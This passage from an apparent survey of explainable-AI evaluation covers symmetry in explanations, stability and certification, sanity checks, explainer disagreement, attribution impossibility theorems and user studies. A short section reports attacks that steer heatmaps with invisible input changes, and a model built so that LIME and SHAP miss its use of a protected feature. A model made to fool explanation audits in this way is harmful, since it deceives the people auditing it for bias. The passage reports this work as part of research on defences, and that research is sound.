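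Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, build the symmetry into the explainer's rules instead of averaging. They sort the operations of many vision transformers into four types: linear maps, products of two quantities that both depend on the input, normalisations and gates, and reindexing, which only moves numbers around. Each type has a rule for passing the prediction score backwards without changing the total. Some transformers divide the image into windows and then shift the windows. This is pure reindexing, so the scores move with the numbers. The researchers prove that the explanations are equivariant under certain conditions and confirm it numerically to machine precision. A network with a different kind of operation, such as a state-space model, would need a fifth rule.

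Symmetry can also guide explanations of a network's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few components, which people then try to interpret. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains the components to stay the same when the input is transformed, and learns a separate matrix that describes how the activations change. For a rotated image, the components can describe the content while the matrix accounts for the rotation.

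### Changing the model instead of the explainer

If a model really uses different evidence after an image is flipped, smoothing its explanations would hide the problem. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* warns of a similar flaw in earlier methods that trained models to produce matching Grad-CAM heatmaps, since two heatmaps can match even when the predictions are based on different evidence.

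Its alternative derives the training signal from the model's responses to parts of the image. A search adds one region at a time until the selected regions alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7. The researchers then train the model so that, on the flipped image, the mirrored regions rank highest in the same order. For one vision transformer, this raised attribution stability from 0.14 to 0.27 and reduced accuracy by 0.28 percentage points. On two convolutional networks, accuracy on transformed images rose by 0.55 and 0.33 points. These small gains are evidence that the training changed the predictions as well as the heatmaps.

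Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, include a symmetry in their definition of an interpretable model. If a model classifies an object as an apple because it is small and round, changes that preserve those two concepts, such as a new background, must not alter the output. They build this requirement into the training objective or the architecture. Their approach takes the explanation's concepts as given and requires the model to ignore everything else, whereas the usual test checks the explanation against the model's existing symmetries.

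### When symmetry forces a tie

Equivariance also limits what an explanation can single out. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, consider a molecule with two nitro groups in mirrored positions. Swapping the groups leaves the molecule unchanged, so an equivariant explainer must score them equally, and Integrated Gradients does. But chemists usually see only a short list of the highest-scoring bonds. If only one of the groups fits on the list, the software typically picks whichever comes first in its table of bonds.

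In six of 25 such molecules, a list of ten bonds included exactly one of the two groups. In all six, the other group explained the model's prediction equally well. The sample is small, but symmetry is common. Xu and colleagues found it in 93.4 per cent of the 4,337 molecules in Mutagenicity, a standard dataset for testing explainers of graph networks. In one molecule, GNNExplainer, which searches for an explanation by optimisation and isn't equivariant, gave one group nearly three times the score of its symmetric counterpart, although the model's outputs for the two were identical.

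The model x₁ OR x₂ has the same problem at (1, 1). A minimal explanation includes only one feature, but swapping the two leaves the input unchanged, so a symmetric explanation must include both or neither. Xu and colleagues prove that an explainer can't return a single answer that is both minimal and symmetric unless some minimal explanation is symmetric. The logical approach to explanation lists {x₁} and {x₂} separately instead of returning a single answer. Xu and colleagues give up minimality and report all interchangeable bonds together, which added an average of 0.43 bonds to each list and removed the arbitrary choices.

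Some of these ties exist only for the model. One of their networks ignored chemical bond types, so it couldn't distinguish atoms that a chemist would treat as different. An equivariant explainer must give such atoms equal scores, even if that looks odd to a chemist.

Repeating the explanation doesn't reveal that a choice was arbitrary. If the software always breaks ties by position in the table, every run produces the same list, and it scores a perfect 1 on a common measure of agreement between runs. If it chooses at random among the interchangeable bonds, it scores 0.80, although its lists explain the model just as well.

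## Whether a stable explanation is more likely to be correct

Exact symmetries are rare in ordinary data. A bank seldom has two applicants with interchangeable records, but it often has two whose incomes differ by a few pounds. Most people would expect nearly the same explanation for both, and stability is the degree to which an explainer meets that expectation. Stability is easier to measure than correctness because it doesn't require knowing the right explanation, so researchers are tempted to use it as a substitute.

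### Measuring stability and repeatability

Dai and colleagues add a little random noise ε to the input many times and average the change in the scores:

average sensitivity = E[ Σᵢ |eᵢ(x + ε) − eᵢ(x)| ]

An average can hide a rare but large change. Yeh and colleagues therefore proposed max-sensitivity, which Sarpong and Commey describe as the largest change within a radius r of the input:

max-sensitivity = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

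The local Lipschitz estimate, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, also divides by the distance between the inputs:

LIP(x) = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, over the same x′

Lower values mean more stability. For the toy model 2x₁ + x₂ + 0·x₃, the gradient is (2, 1, 0) everywhere, so it gets 0 on all three measures. An explainer that always returns the wrong answer (0, 0, 1) also gets 0. Gradient times input has a Lipschitz value of 2, because raising x₁ by 0.1 raises that feature's score by 0.2. Multiplying every feature's score by ten makes an explainer look ten times less stable, although the ranking of the features stays the same.

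No program can check every neighbour of an image, so the maximum comes from a sample and may be far too low. In *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) sampled 50 neighbours for each of 50 photographs. The gradient's average Lipschitz value was 0.64 with random neighbours and 10.51 with neighbours chosen in the direction that lowered the model's output.

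We measure repeatability by running the explainer several times on the same input and comparing the results, for example by the spread of each feature's score or the overlap between the lists of top features. If two runs of LIME each list five features and three appear in both lists, the runs name seven different features and their overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. LIME's sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of altered copies, so halving the error takes about four times as many copies. With enough copies, LIME's runs will agree almost perfectly, but they will agree on the best linear fit even where a linear model describes the prediction badly.

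Repeated runs also show how large a change must be to exceed the explainer's own sampling noise. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines how explanations change when numerical columns are divided into ranges, and notes that earlier work had not compared such changes with this noise. Sampling noise may also affect stability scores. In the study by Xu-Darme and colleagues, SmoothGrad had a Lipschitz value of 2.99 with random neighbours, worse than the plain gradient it is supposed to stabilise. They averaged only ten noisy copies per explanation, so some of this apparent instability may be random variation that would also appear between two runs on the same photograph.

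### How tiny changes alter an attribution

In 2019, Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. showed that changes to an image that were too small to see could transform its heatmap while the prediction stayed the same, and could even steer the heatmap towards a chosen pattern. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2025) cites four more papers from 2019 and 2020 with similar findings.

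Dombrowski and colleagues attributed the effect to the curvature of the model. For a small change δ and a smooth function f,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

∇f(x + δ) ≈ ∇f(x) + Hδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slopes change. Someone who wants to keep the prediction can choose a δ for which ∇f(x)·δ is zero. The output then changes only through the last term, which contains δ twice and is therefore tiny. The gradient changes by Hδ, which can be large if the model is strongly curved. An image has thousands of pixels, so there are many directions to choose from.

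The function 5 + 0.001·sin(1000x) is an extreme case, with a second derivative that reaches 1,000. Moving x from 0 to π/1000 (about 0.00314) leaves the output at exactly 5 but changes the gradient from 1 to −1.

These findings matter for security because people may use explanations to decide whether to trust a model. Besides altering inputs, an adversary can alter the model or its training data so that the explanations look harmless. For example, Slack and colleagues designed a model so that LIME and SHAP failed to detect its use of a protected feature.

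### Defences and certificates

One defence is to make the model smoother. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove that this stabilises SHAP and other explainers that work by removing features. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. A Shapley value averages differences between two outputs. When the input moves by a distance D, each output moves by at most L·D, so each score moves by at most 2L·D. Over d features, the Euclidean distance between the two explanations is therefore at most

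2 · √d · L · D

The bound can be loose. For the toy model, it allows a Lipschitz value of about 7.7, while the true value is 2. For a 784-pixel image, it allows 56L. The bound also requires the model to be smooth on inputs with features set to zero. In experiments on simulated and real data, Khan and colleagues found that smoother models did have more stable explanations.

This kind of smoothness doesn't keep the gradient stable. The slope of the function 5 + 0.001·sin(1000x) never exceeds 1, so the theorem applies with L = 1. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley value is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 0.00314, but the gradient changes sign between them. Stabilising the gradient requires limiting curvature as well as slope. Some researchers have tried to do this by adding penalties during training. Others have improved the sampling in LIME and SHAP, or tried to detect manipulated inputs.

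None of those empirical defences comes with a guarantee. A certificate does, for changes up to a stated size. Levine and colleagues produced an early one in 2019, a lower limit on how many of the top k pixels would stay the same. Anani and colleagues certify individual pixels, for any explainer, in four steps:

1. Add random noise to the image and run the explainer, 100 times in all.
2. In each heatmap, mark the top K per cent of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
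3. For each pixel, test whether it has the same mark with a probability above 0.75.
4. Certify the pixels that pass, and leave the others undecided.

With a noise level of σ = 0.15, the certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.10, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A change to the image of Euclidean length below 0.10 cannot alter a certified mark, apart from a 0.1 per cent risk that sampling error made the test wrong. This radius is small. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 image, it lets each value change by about 0.0003. If the values run from 0 to 1, that is less than a tenth of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The certificate applies to the marks after averaging over noise, not to the explainer's original heatmap.

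Anani and colleagues tested 12 explainers on five ImageNet networks. When they computed heatmaps at the input, they could certify almost no pixels for the gradient-based explainers, apart from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). LRP and RISE, which averages the model's output over many random masks, gave the best combination of stability, localisation and deletion scores.

### Whether instability is evidence of error

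Dai and colleagues argue for treating instability as a warning. If an explainer returns very different explanations for similar inputs, it isn't credible that all of them are correct. They add that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed unstable explanations even where the model was stable.

The argument is strongest for repeatability, because the model and the input are identical in every run. If two runs of LIME rank the features differently, at least one did not find the best linear fit. The argument extends to different inputs only if the model treats them alike.

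Xu-Darme and colleagues reject, as a general rule, the assumption that a stable explanation is more likely to be correct. If the model's output changes sharply near an input, a correct explanation must change too, and a less correct explainer that stays constant will score better on a stability test. Suppose a faulty lending model approves everyone except applicants with incomes between £30,000 and £30,010. Income is the only reason it refuses someone who earns £30,005. An explainer that averages over incomes several thousand pounds either side would give income almost no weight, so its explanation would be stable but wrong. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, likewise warn that an explainer can hide a model's vulnerability to small changes if it treats nearby inputs alike even when their predictions differ.

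But smoothing doesn't always reduce correctness. Sarpong and Commey report a proof by Yeh and colleagues that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs lowers its max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not worsen its infidelity. They conclude that the real conflict is between describing the model at one point and describing it over a neighbourhood. An averaged gradient is more useful for the function 5 + 0.001·sin(1000x) because its ripple is too small to matter, but the applicant in the lending example needs a description of the model at their own data point.

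Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Robustness* that a stability test can easily compare inputs that the model treats differently. Adding random noise of up to 0.05 to an image changed the predicted class about half the time, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it 85 per cent of the time. They therefore compare explanations only between inputs with the same predicted class and a similar logit, the model's internal score for that class. To produce such inputs, they train a small image generator for each photograph.

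The new measure ranked the explainers in the same order on accurate and inaccurate networks. An older sensitivity measure did not, placing Integrated Gradients last on a network with 83.9 per cent accuracy and fourth on one with 56.9 per cent. This suggests that the new measure depends less on the model, but it doesn't show that the measure is right, since an explainer whose scores are always small would also rank well on every network. The requirement that outputs be similar is also loose, because logits in the example images can differ by up to 5, which can change the odds of a class by a factor of about 150. Requiring identical outputs wouldn't solve the problem, because a model can give the same output for different reasons. For example, the model x₁ OR x₂ returns 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the feature responsible is x₁ in the first case and x₂ in the second.

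### Scrambling the model

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested explainers in a different way. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, working back from the output towards the input, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. They also trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network. If an explainer's heatmaps look the same in either comparison, they can't be showing what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that keeps only positive signals on the way back, did badly.

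An explanation scores well on a stability test if it stays the same and on a randomisation test if it changes, so the two tests catch different failures. An explainer that always returns (0, 0, 1) is perfectly stable but fails a randomisation test, while one that returns random noise is completely unstable but passes.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that the success of noise is a serious weakness. The tests often compare heatmaps A and B by structural similarity, which includes the factor

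(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two heatmaps in a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the heatmaps count as very different. The gradients of deep networks often resemble noise, which helps gradient-based explainers pass.

A correct explainer may also change little when a test randomises part of the network. Binder and colleagues divide the network into lower layers φ, which stay fixed, and upper layers g, which the test randomises. If φ(x) does not depend on a pixel, g(φ(x)) does not depend on it either, so a correct explanation gives that pixel a score of zero before and after randomisation. In one of their examples, the surface of a lake was unimportant to the lower layers of a network and stayed unimportant after they randomised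 everything above. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores, so a correct explanation should have stayed similar.

Other critics found that results depended on details of the test. Integrated Gradients passed when the test kept the signs of the explainer's scores and failed when the test dropped them. The same explainer could also do well on one task and badly on another. Guided Backpropagation and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation changed less than the gradient under randomisation, but did clearly better when Binder and colleagues hid parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. Removal tests have their own faults, but the disagreement between the two kinds of test shows that a randomisation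 score is a poor way to rank explainers.

Binder and colleagues don't dispute that an explanation should depend on the model's parameters. If every layer of a model has been randomised and its outputs have clearly changed, an explainer that still returns the same signed scores is very hard to defend.

### Measuring stability and correctness together

Xu-Darme and colleagues compared rankings of seven explainers by stability and by six measures of correctness. Stability, measured by the Lipschitz estimate, had an average rank correlation of 0.49 with the correctness measures, but the correlation was 0.04 with the deletion score and 0.82 with a measure of how well the explanation predicts the model's output on nearby inputs. Shanklin and colleagues found that measures of correctness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so whether stability appears to predict correctness depends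 partly on which measure of correctness is used. With only seven explainers, even a correlation of 0.57 had a p-value of 0.18, meaning that a correlation at least that strong would arise 18% of the time if the rankings were unrelated.

They also proposed a stability measure that takes the model into account. It treats the scores as slopes and uses them to build a linear approximation of the model around each input:

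Eₓ(z) = f(x) + e(x)·(z − x)

For two neighbouring inputs, the new measure divides the gap between their approximations at the midpoint by the distance between the inputs. The constant explainers that got perfect Lipschitz scores did badly on it. Its ranking exactly matched the one by nearby prediction, but this is weak evidence that stability predicts correctness, because the measure already partly tests correctness. If both approximations are accurate at the midpoint, they must be close to each other. The measure also favours the gradient over gradient times input, because the latter's scores aren't slopes.

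Two other studies found explainers that were stable but not correct. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable explainer but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less stable and had higher fidelity. Anani and colleagues found a clearer case when they computed heatmaps at a network's last spatial layer. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation had the highest share of certified pixels, but when four photographs of different classes were placed in a grid, they picked out the right one no better than chance. Their heatmaps showed almost the same grid-like pattern for every image. Deleting the highlighted pixels still lowered the model's confidence sharply, probably because the pattern disrupted the image, so a user who checked only stability and deletion would have chosen these two uninformative explainers.

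The evidence from text is weaker. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* reports that SHAP explanations on film review sentences were more stable for the language model RoBERTa than for BERT (0.20 against 0.11) but had lower fidelity (0.0025 against 0.0199). The paper defines fidelity as a drop in confidence in one place and as a correlation in another, so the fidelity figures are hard to interpret.

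*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) proposes sensitivity consistency, which tests whether the features that affect the prediction most also affect the explanation most. This avoids rewarding explanations that never change. Tan divides an image into 15 to 20 regions, hides random combinations of them 5,000 times, and records how much the prediction and the explanation change each time. Each region gets one score for its effect on the prediction and another for its effect on the explanation. The metric is the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. It compares the order of the regions, so the explanation need not change by the same amount as the prediction.

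On handwritten digits, every explainer except Grad-CAM scored above 0.6. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, DeepLIFT scored highest, at 0.35, while Layer-wise Relevance Propagation fell from 0.61 to about zero. Tan also applied the method to groups of network parameters, where the highest average on the digits was only 0.32.

A low score need not mean that an explanation is wrong. The toy model's gradient is (2, 1, 0) whichever features we hide, so hiding them never changes the explanation and there is no variation for the correlation to measure. An explainer that correctly reports the slopes of a linear model therefore can't score well. Tan acknowledges that hiding regions also produces unfamiliar inputs, as removal tests do. In a small study, the 21 participants tended to prefer the explainers that scored well, but this is evidence that the explanations are plausible rather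 than correct.

### Agreement between explainers

If several explainers identify the same feature, the result seems less likely to be an accident of one method. But explainers often disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared six explainers and reported that 84 per cent of the practitioners interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their daily work.

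Explainers can disagree without any of them being wrong. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to choices about how to fill in missing features and how to divide the effects of interactions. Sarpong and Commey treat disagreement as informative only between explainers with the same value function and baseline.

Agreement between explainers is evidence that they are correct if their errors are independent. Suppose three explainers each identify the most important of ten features 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other nine. All three will name the right feature in 34.3 per cent of cases (0.7³) and the same wrong feature in 0.03 per cent (0.3³ / 81). When they agree, they are right 99.9 per cent of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, they always agree but are right 70 per cent of the time, so the second and third explainers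 add no information.

Real explainers share many sources of error. LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on artificial inputs, so the attack by Slack and colleagues could make both attribute a prediction to the same harmless feature. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and gradient times input all depend on the model's gradients.

Schuster and Boge set stricter conditions for counting agreement as support. The explainers must have the same goal, and each must be stable by itself. They must also give different explanations for clearly different cases, since explanations that agree in every case may not depend on the model. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives an example of uninformative agreement, using 27 models that predict wine quality about equally well. One of its tests applies only when two models have different top features. LIME ranked the same feature first for practically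 every model and wine, so the test almost never applied, and LIME's perfect score of 1.00 is weak evidence that its explanations are correct.

Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explainers agree more, with a setting that controls how much. Such training may make the model simpler and easier to explain, but the agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are correct. *XALIGN* (2026) claims only that agreement between methods helps to rule out an artefact of one technique, and that disagreement shows analysts where to look more closely.

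### An experiment that could settle the question

Schuster and Boge point out that existing studies show how instability and disagreement undermine trust in explanations, but not how strongly stability and agreement correlate with correctness. They propose measuring this correlation on benchmarks whose correct answers are known.

Existing studies mostly compare average scores for a handful of explainers, so a user can't tell from them whether an unusually unstable explanation of one prediction is more likely to be wrong. To test this, researchers would need to compare explanations from the same explainer. The additive models of Carmichael and Scheirer would be suitable, because their formulas give each feature's exact contribution. For every explanation, researchers could record its stability, repeatability, agreement with other explainers and error.

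They would also need to vary how jagged the models are, for example by adding ripples of known size to some of the terms. If instability is evidence of error, unstable explanations should have larger errors at every level of jaggedness. If the critics are right, this relationship should weaken as the models become more jagged, and eventually the most stable explanations should be the least accurate. If stability predicts correctness only on the smooth models, users would have to measure a model's smoothness near the input before treating a stable explanation as more trustworthy.

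## What a person can conclude from a feature score

An explainer may compute its scores correctly and still mislead readers, who usually want to know how the model would respond to a different input. A loan applicant, for example, wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a developer wants to know whether an X-ray model would change its answer if the timestamp were removed.

A feature can have a correct positive score even when increasing it would lower the output. For example, f(x) = x(4 − x) equals 3 at x = 3 and 0 at a baseline of x = 0. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between these two outputs. Since x is the only feature, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and every other complete explainer must give it a score of +3. This score is correct because moving x from 0 to 3 adds 3 to the output. But the slope, 4 − 2x, is −2 at x = 3, and raising x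 to 3.1 lowers the output to 2.79.

| x | Output | Score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +3 | +2 |
| 2 | 4 | +4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | +3 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

The score is the same at x = 1 and x = 3, although a small increase in x raises the output at one point and lowers it at the other. At x = 4 the score is zero, yet the output is more sensitive to x there than at any other point in the table.

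### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem can arise at any input if the explainer is complete and linear and the class of possible models is rich enough. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Together with completeness, this fixes the scores for every such model:

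φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − the average of fⱼ over the baseline

The first term depends on the model's value at the input, and the second depends on its values at the baseline, which may be far from the input. Neither term depends on how the model's output changes when xⱼ changes slightly.

The richness condition concerns the class of models that the user's model could have come from. The class must include models that show the behaviour the user wants to detect near the input, such as a rising output, and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks can represent such functions. The baseline must also include some values outside the neighbourhood in question. Three models at x = 3, with a baseline of 0, illustrate what such a class allows.

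| Model | Output near x = 3 as x increases | Score |
|---|---|---|
| x(4 − x) | Falls | +3 |
| x | Rises | +3 |
| 4 up to x = 2, then x(4 − x) | Falls | −1 |

The first two models have the same feature score but behave in opposite ways near the input. The third has a different score from the first, even though the two are identical near the input. We can give a feature any score by changing the model only at the baseline, which leaves its behaviour near the input unchanged.

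Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative is that it falls. The user sees the score φ and, with probability h(φ), concludes that the output falls. Specificity is the user's lowest chance of being right across all models whose output rises with the feature, and sensitivity is the lowest chance across all models whose output falls. Both equal 1 for a user who is always right and ½ for one who tosses a coin.

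Since a rising and a falling model share the score +3, the user must treat them alike. Specificity is therefore at most 1 − h(3) and sensitivity at most h(3), which gives

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The coin-tosser already reaches 1. No rule for interpreting the scores, however clever, comes with a better guarantee than guessing.

This is a worst-case result, so users won't necessarily be wrong half the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how often the sign of a score is wrong for curves of the form axⁿ − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. With n = 2, x = 1 and a baseline spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, the score is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31 per cent of the time. The general result, an error rate between 25 and 50 per cent, holds for baselines that average zero. With a single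 baseline point at 0.9, the signs in this example would disagree less than 1 per cent of the time.

### Spurious features and advice to applicants

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a watermark may check whether the watermark's pixels have scores near zero. The theorem shows that the output may still change with those pixels even if their scores are zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues concluded from Shapley values close to zero that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. A high score also does not guarantee that the output is sensitive to the feature, as the Integrated Gradients score of 1 on the flat part of min(x, 1) showed.

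Advice about how to change an outcome, which researchers call recourse, depends on the direction of the effect. Suppose a bank's model awards x(4 − x) points, where x is an applicant's number of credit cards. An applicant with three cards has a feature score of +3 for them and might reasonably open a fourth, but that would reduce the points from 3 to 0. Closing one would raise the points to 4.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks are more predictable than the theorem requires. They trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image collections. For 20 test inputs per network, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range and recorded the effect on the output. They checked whether the scores predicted the better direction and identified the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random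 guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no explainer clearly beat guessing on the images. The image test was hard because a single pixel usually has very little effect on the output.

### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. For f(x) = x(4 − x), running the model at 2.9 and 3.1 gives 3.19 and 2.79, which shows that lowering x slightly from 3 increases the output.

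Testing whether a model ignores a feature takes more queries, because the output might change only in a narrow part of the range. Suppose the output never changes by more than L per unit of the feature. A bump of height ε must then be at least 2ε/L wide. If we try n random values from a range of width δ, the chance of hitting the bump is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a bump of 0.01, five queries find the bump 92 per cent of the time. There are no false alarms, because a model that ignores the feature returns the same output every time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may act together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90 per cent. An applicant usually has no access to the bank's model, so the bank would have to run the queries.

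The theorem no longer applies when the class of models is small enough. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so the usual explainers recover its behaviour exactly. The theorem also doesn't apply to the gradient for sufficiently small changes, because the gradient measures the slope at the input and ignores the baseline. It still applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients if the only restriction on the model is a limit on steepness.

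But "sufficiently small" can be very small, as the rippling function 5 + 0.001·sin(1000x) showed. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalize this in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a sample of other inputs that the prediction alone would not rule out. The gradient is uninformative if all we know is that the model is differentiable, even with a limit on its slope. It becomes informative if we also know a limit on how quickly the slope can change. Suppose we know that the slope of x(4 − x) changes by at most 2 per unit. The slope is −2 at x = 3, so it can't reach zero until x has moved a full unit in either direction. The output must therefore fall all the way from x = 2 to x = 4.

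SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth, but not for trees of unlimited depth. With unlimited depth, it is uninformative even for additive models built from one-feature trees, although additive models suit SHAP best. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't change this. A rule that guarantees the same label throughout a region remains informative for trees of unlimited depth, which is a reason to prefer explanations with guarantees. A rule that allows exceptions is uninformative for these trees because the exceptions could be anywhere.

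This standard counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. A developer looking for bugs can act on a hint that is only probably right, and Günther and colleagues accept that explanations that are uninformative by this standard may be useful for debugging. They consider such explanations a problem in high-stakes settings, where people expect to rely on them. They want explainers to report how simple or stable the model is along with the scores.

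### An experiment with four levels of correctness

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how people use explanations in practice, which a theorem can't show. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, they varied the correctness of a heatmap while keeping its appearance the same. They recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and randomly assigned them to four groups. Each person saw curves of 200 time points with a heatmap on top, and predicted whether an AI would label each curve A or B.

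Each curve was a random walk with a peak added for class A or a valley for class B. The added shape was 30 time points wide and appeared at a random position. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the added one. The heatmap showed where to look but not which class the curve belonged to, so people had to work that out from the curve's shape.

The AI's "decision" in the experiment was the class that the researchers had built into each curve, not the output of a trained model, so they knew the correct explanation and could make it less accurate by a chosen amount. They shifted the highlighted region sideways until 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it covered the added shape. Even the 100 per cent heatmaps contained some random noise to make them look realistic. Participants practised predicting the AI's decision on 20 curves, seeing the answer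 after each one, and then predicted 20 more without feedback, with the heatmaps visible throughout. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy, per cent | Standard deviation | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0 | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5 | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4 | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5 | 12.5 | 2 |

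Baer and colleagues decided in advance that a drop in accuracy of 10 percentage points, or two more errors in 20 predictions, would matter. Compared with fully correct heatmaps, accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70 per cent correctness and 16.5 points lower at 55 per cent. Both differences were statistically significant, as was the 8.1-point drop between 85 and 70 per cent.

The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The data are compatible with no loss and with a loss large enough to matter.

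Between 70 and 55 per cent correctness, the researchers found no significant drop in performance and could rule out a drop of 10 points. They interpret this as a threshold between 70 and 100 per cent, below which further errors make little difference. But the group at 70 per cent was only 4.4 points above chance, so its performance could hardly fall further. The result shows that the heatmaps had stopped being useful in this task, but further errors might still matter in a task where a 70 per cent correct explanation helped people.

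The averages also don't show how sharply participants were split. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 80 per cent of the decisions, while many of the others stayed near chance. When heatmaps were 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody predicted more than 75 per cent of the decisions. Lower correctness mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use the heatmap.

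Some participants also predicted well without correctly describing the rule. Of those 23 successful participants, 12 correctly described the peaks and valleys, 9 described some other pattern and 2 described none. Some of the other 11 may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words. Participants' own sense of understanding was unreliable. At 55 per cent correctness, 37 per cent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were barely better than guesses.

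### Why earlier studies found little relation

Earlier studies had given little reason to expect correctness to have an effect. In a 50-person test in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), people using saliency maps correctly identified which of two concepts mattered more to a model 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), by Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, found that heatmaps helped people notice some of the features a network responded to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images. A review of such studies, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found that other types of explanation usually outperformed saliency maps.

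*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) compared how useful six explainers were to people with how they scored on deletion, a correctness metric. The 1,150 participants studied a model's predictions with or without heatmaps, then predicted its decisions on new images with the heatmaps hidden. Heatmaps helped in two of three tasks. In one of these, where the model told huskies from wolves by the background, people trained with Grad-CAM reached 84 per cent accuracy by the last session, compared with 63 per cent for people who saw no heatmaps. But explainers with better deletion scores were no more useful, and possibly less so. No explainer helped in the third task, where the model told kit foxes from red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap can show that the ears matter without showing what about them matters.

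In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) also found a mismatch between metrics and human performance. They asked 166 people to estimate a classifier's accuracy on 12 kinds of object. Guided Backpropagation had the best values on four of seven metrics, but people given Grad-CAM made the best estimates, missing by 18.1 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. Within the LIME group, estimates tended to be more accurate when deletion scores were better, but less accurate when insertion scores were better.

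Not all of these studies tested whether explanations identify what drives the model. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) found correlations of only −0.12 to 0.22 between three metrics and how well people judged whether a classifier was right. But all three metrics measure how much the heatmap overlaps with boxes that people drew around the object, which is closer to plausibility than correctness. Participants could also often recognise the object without the heatmap.

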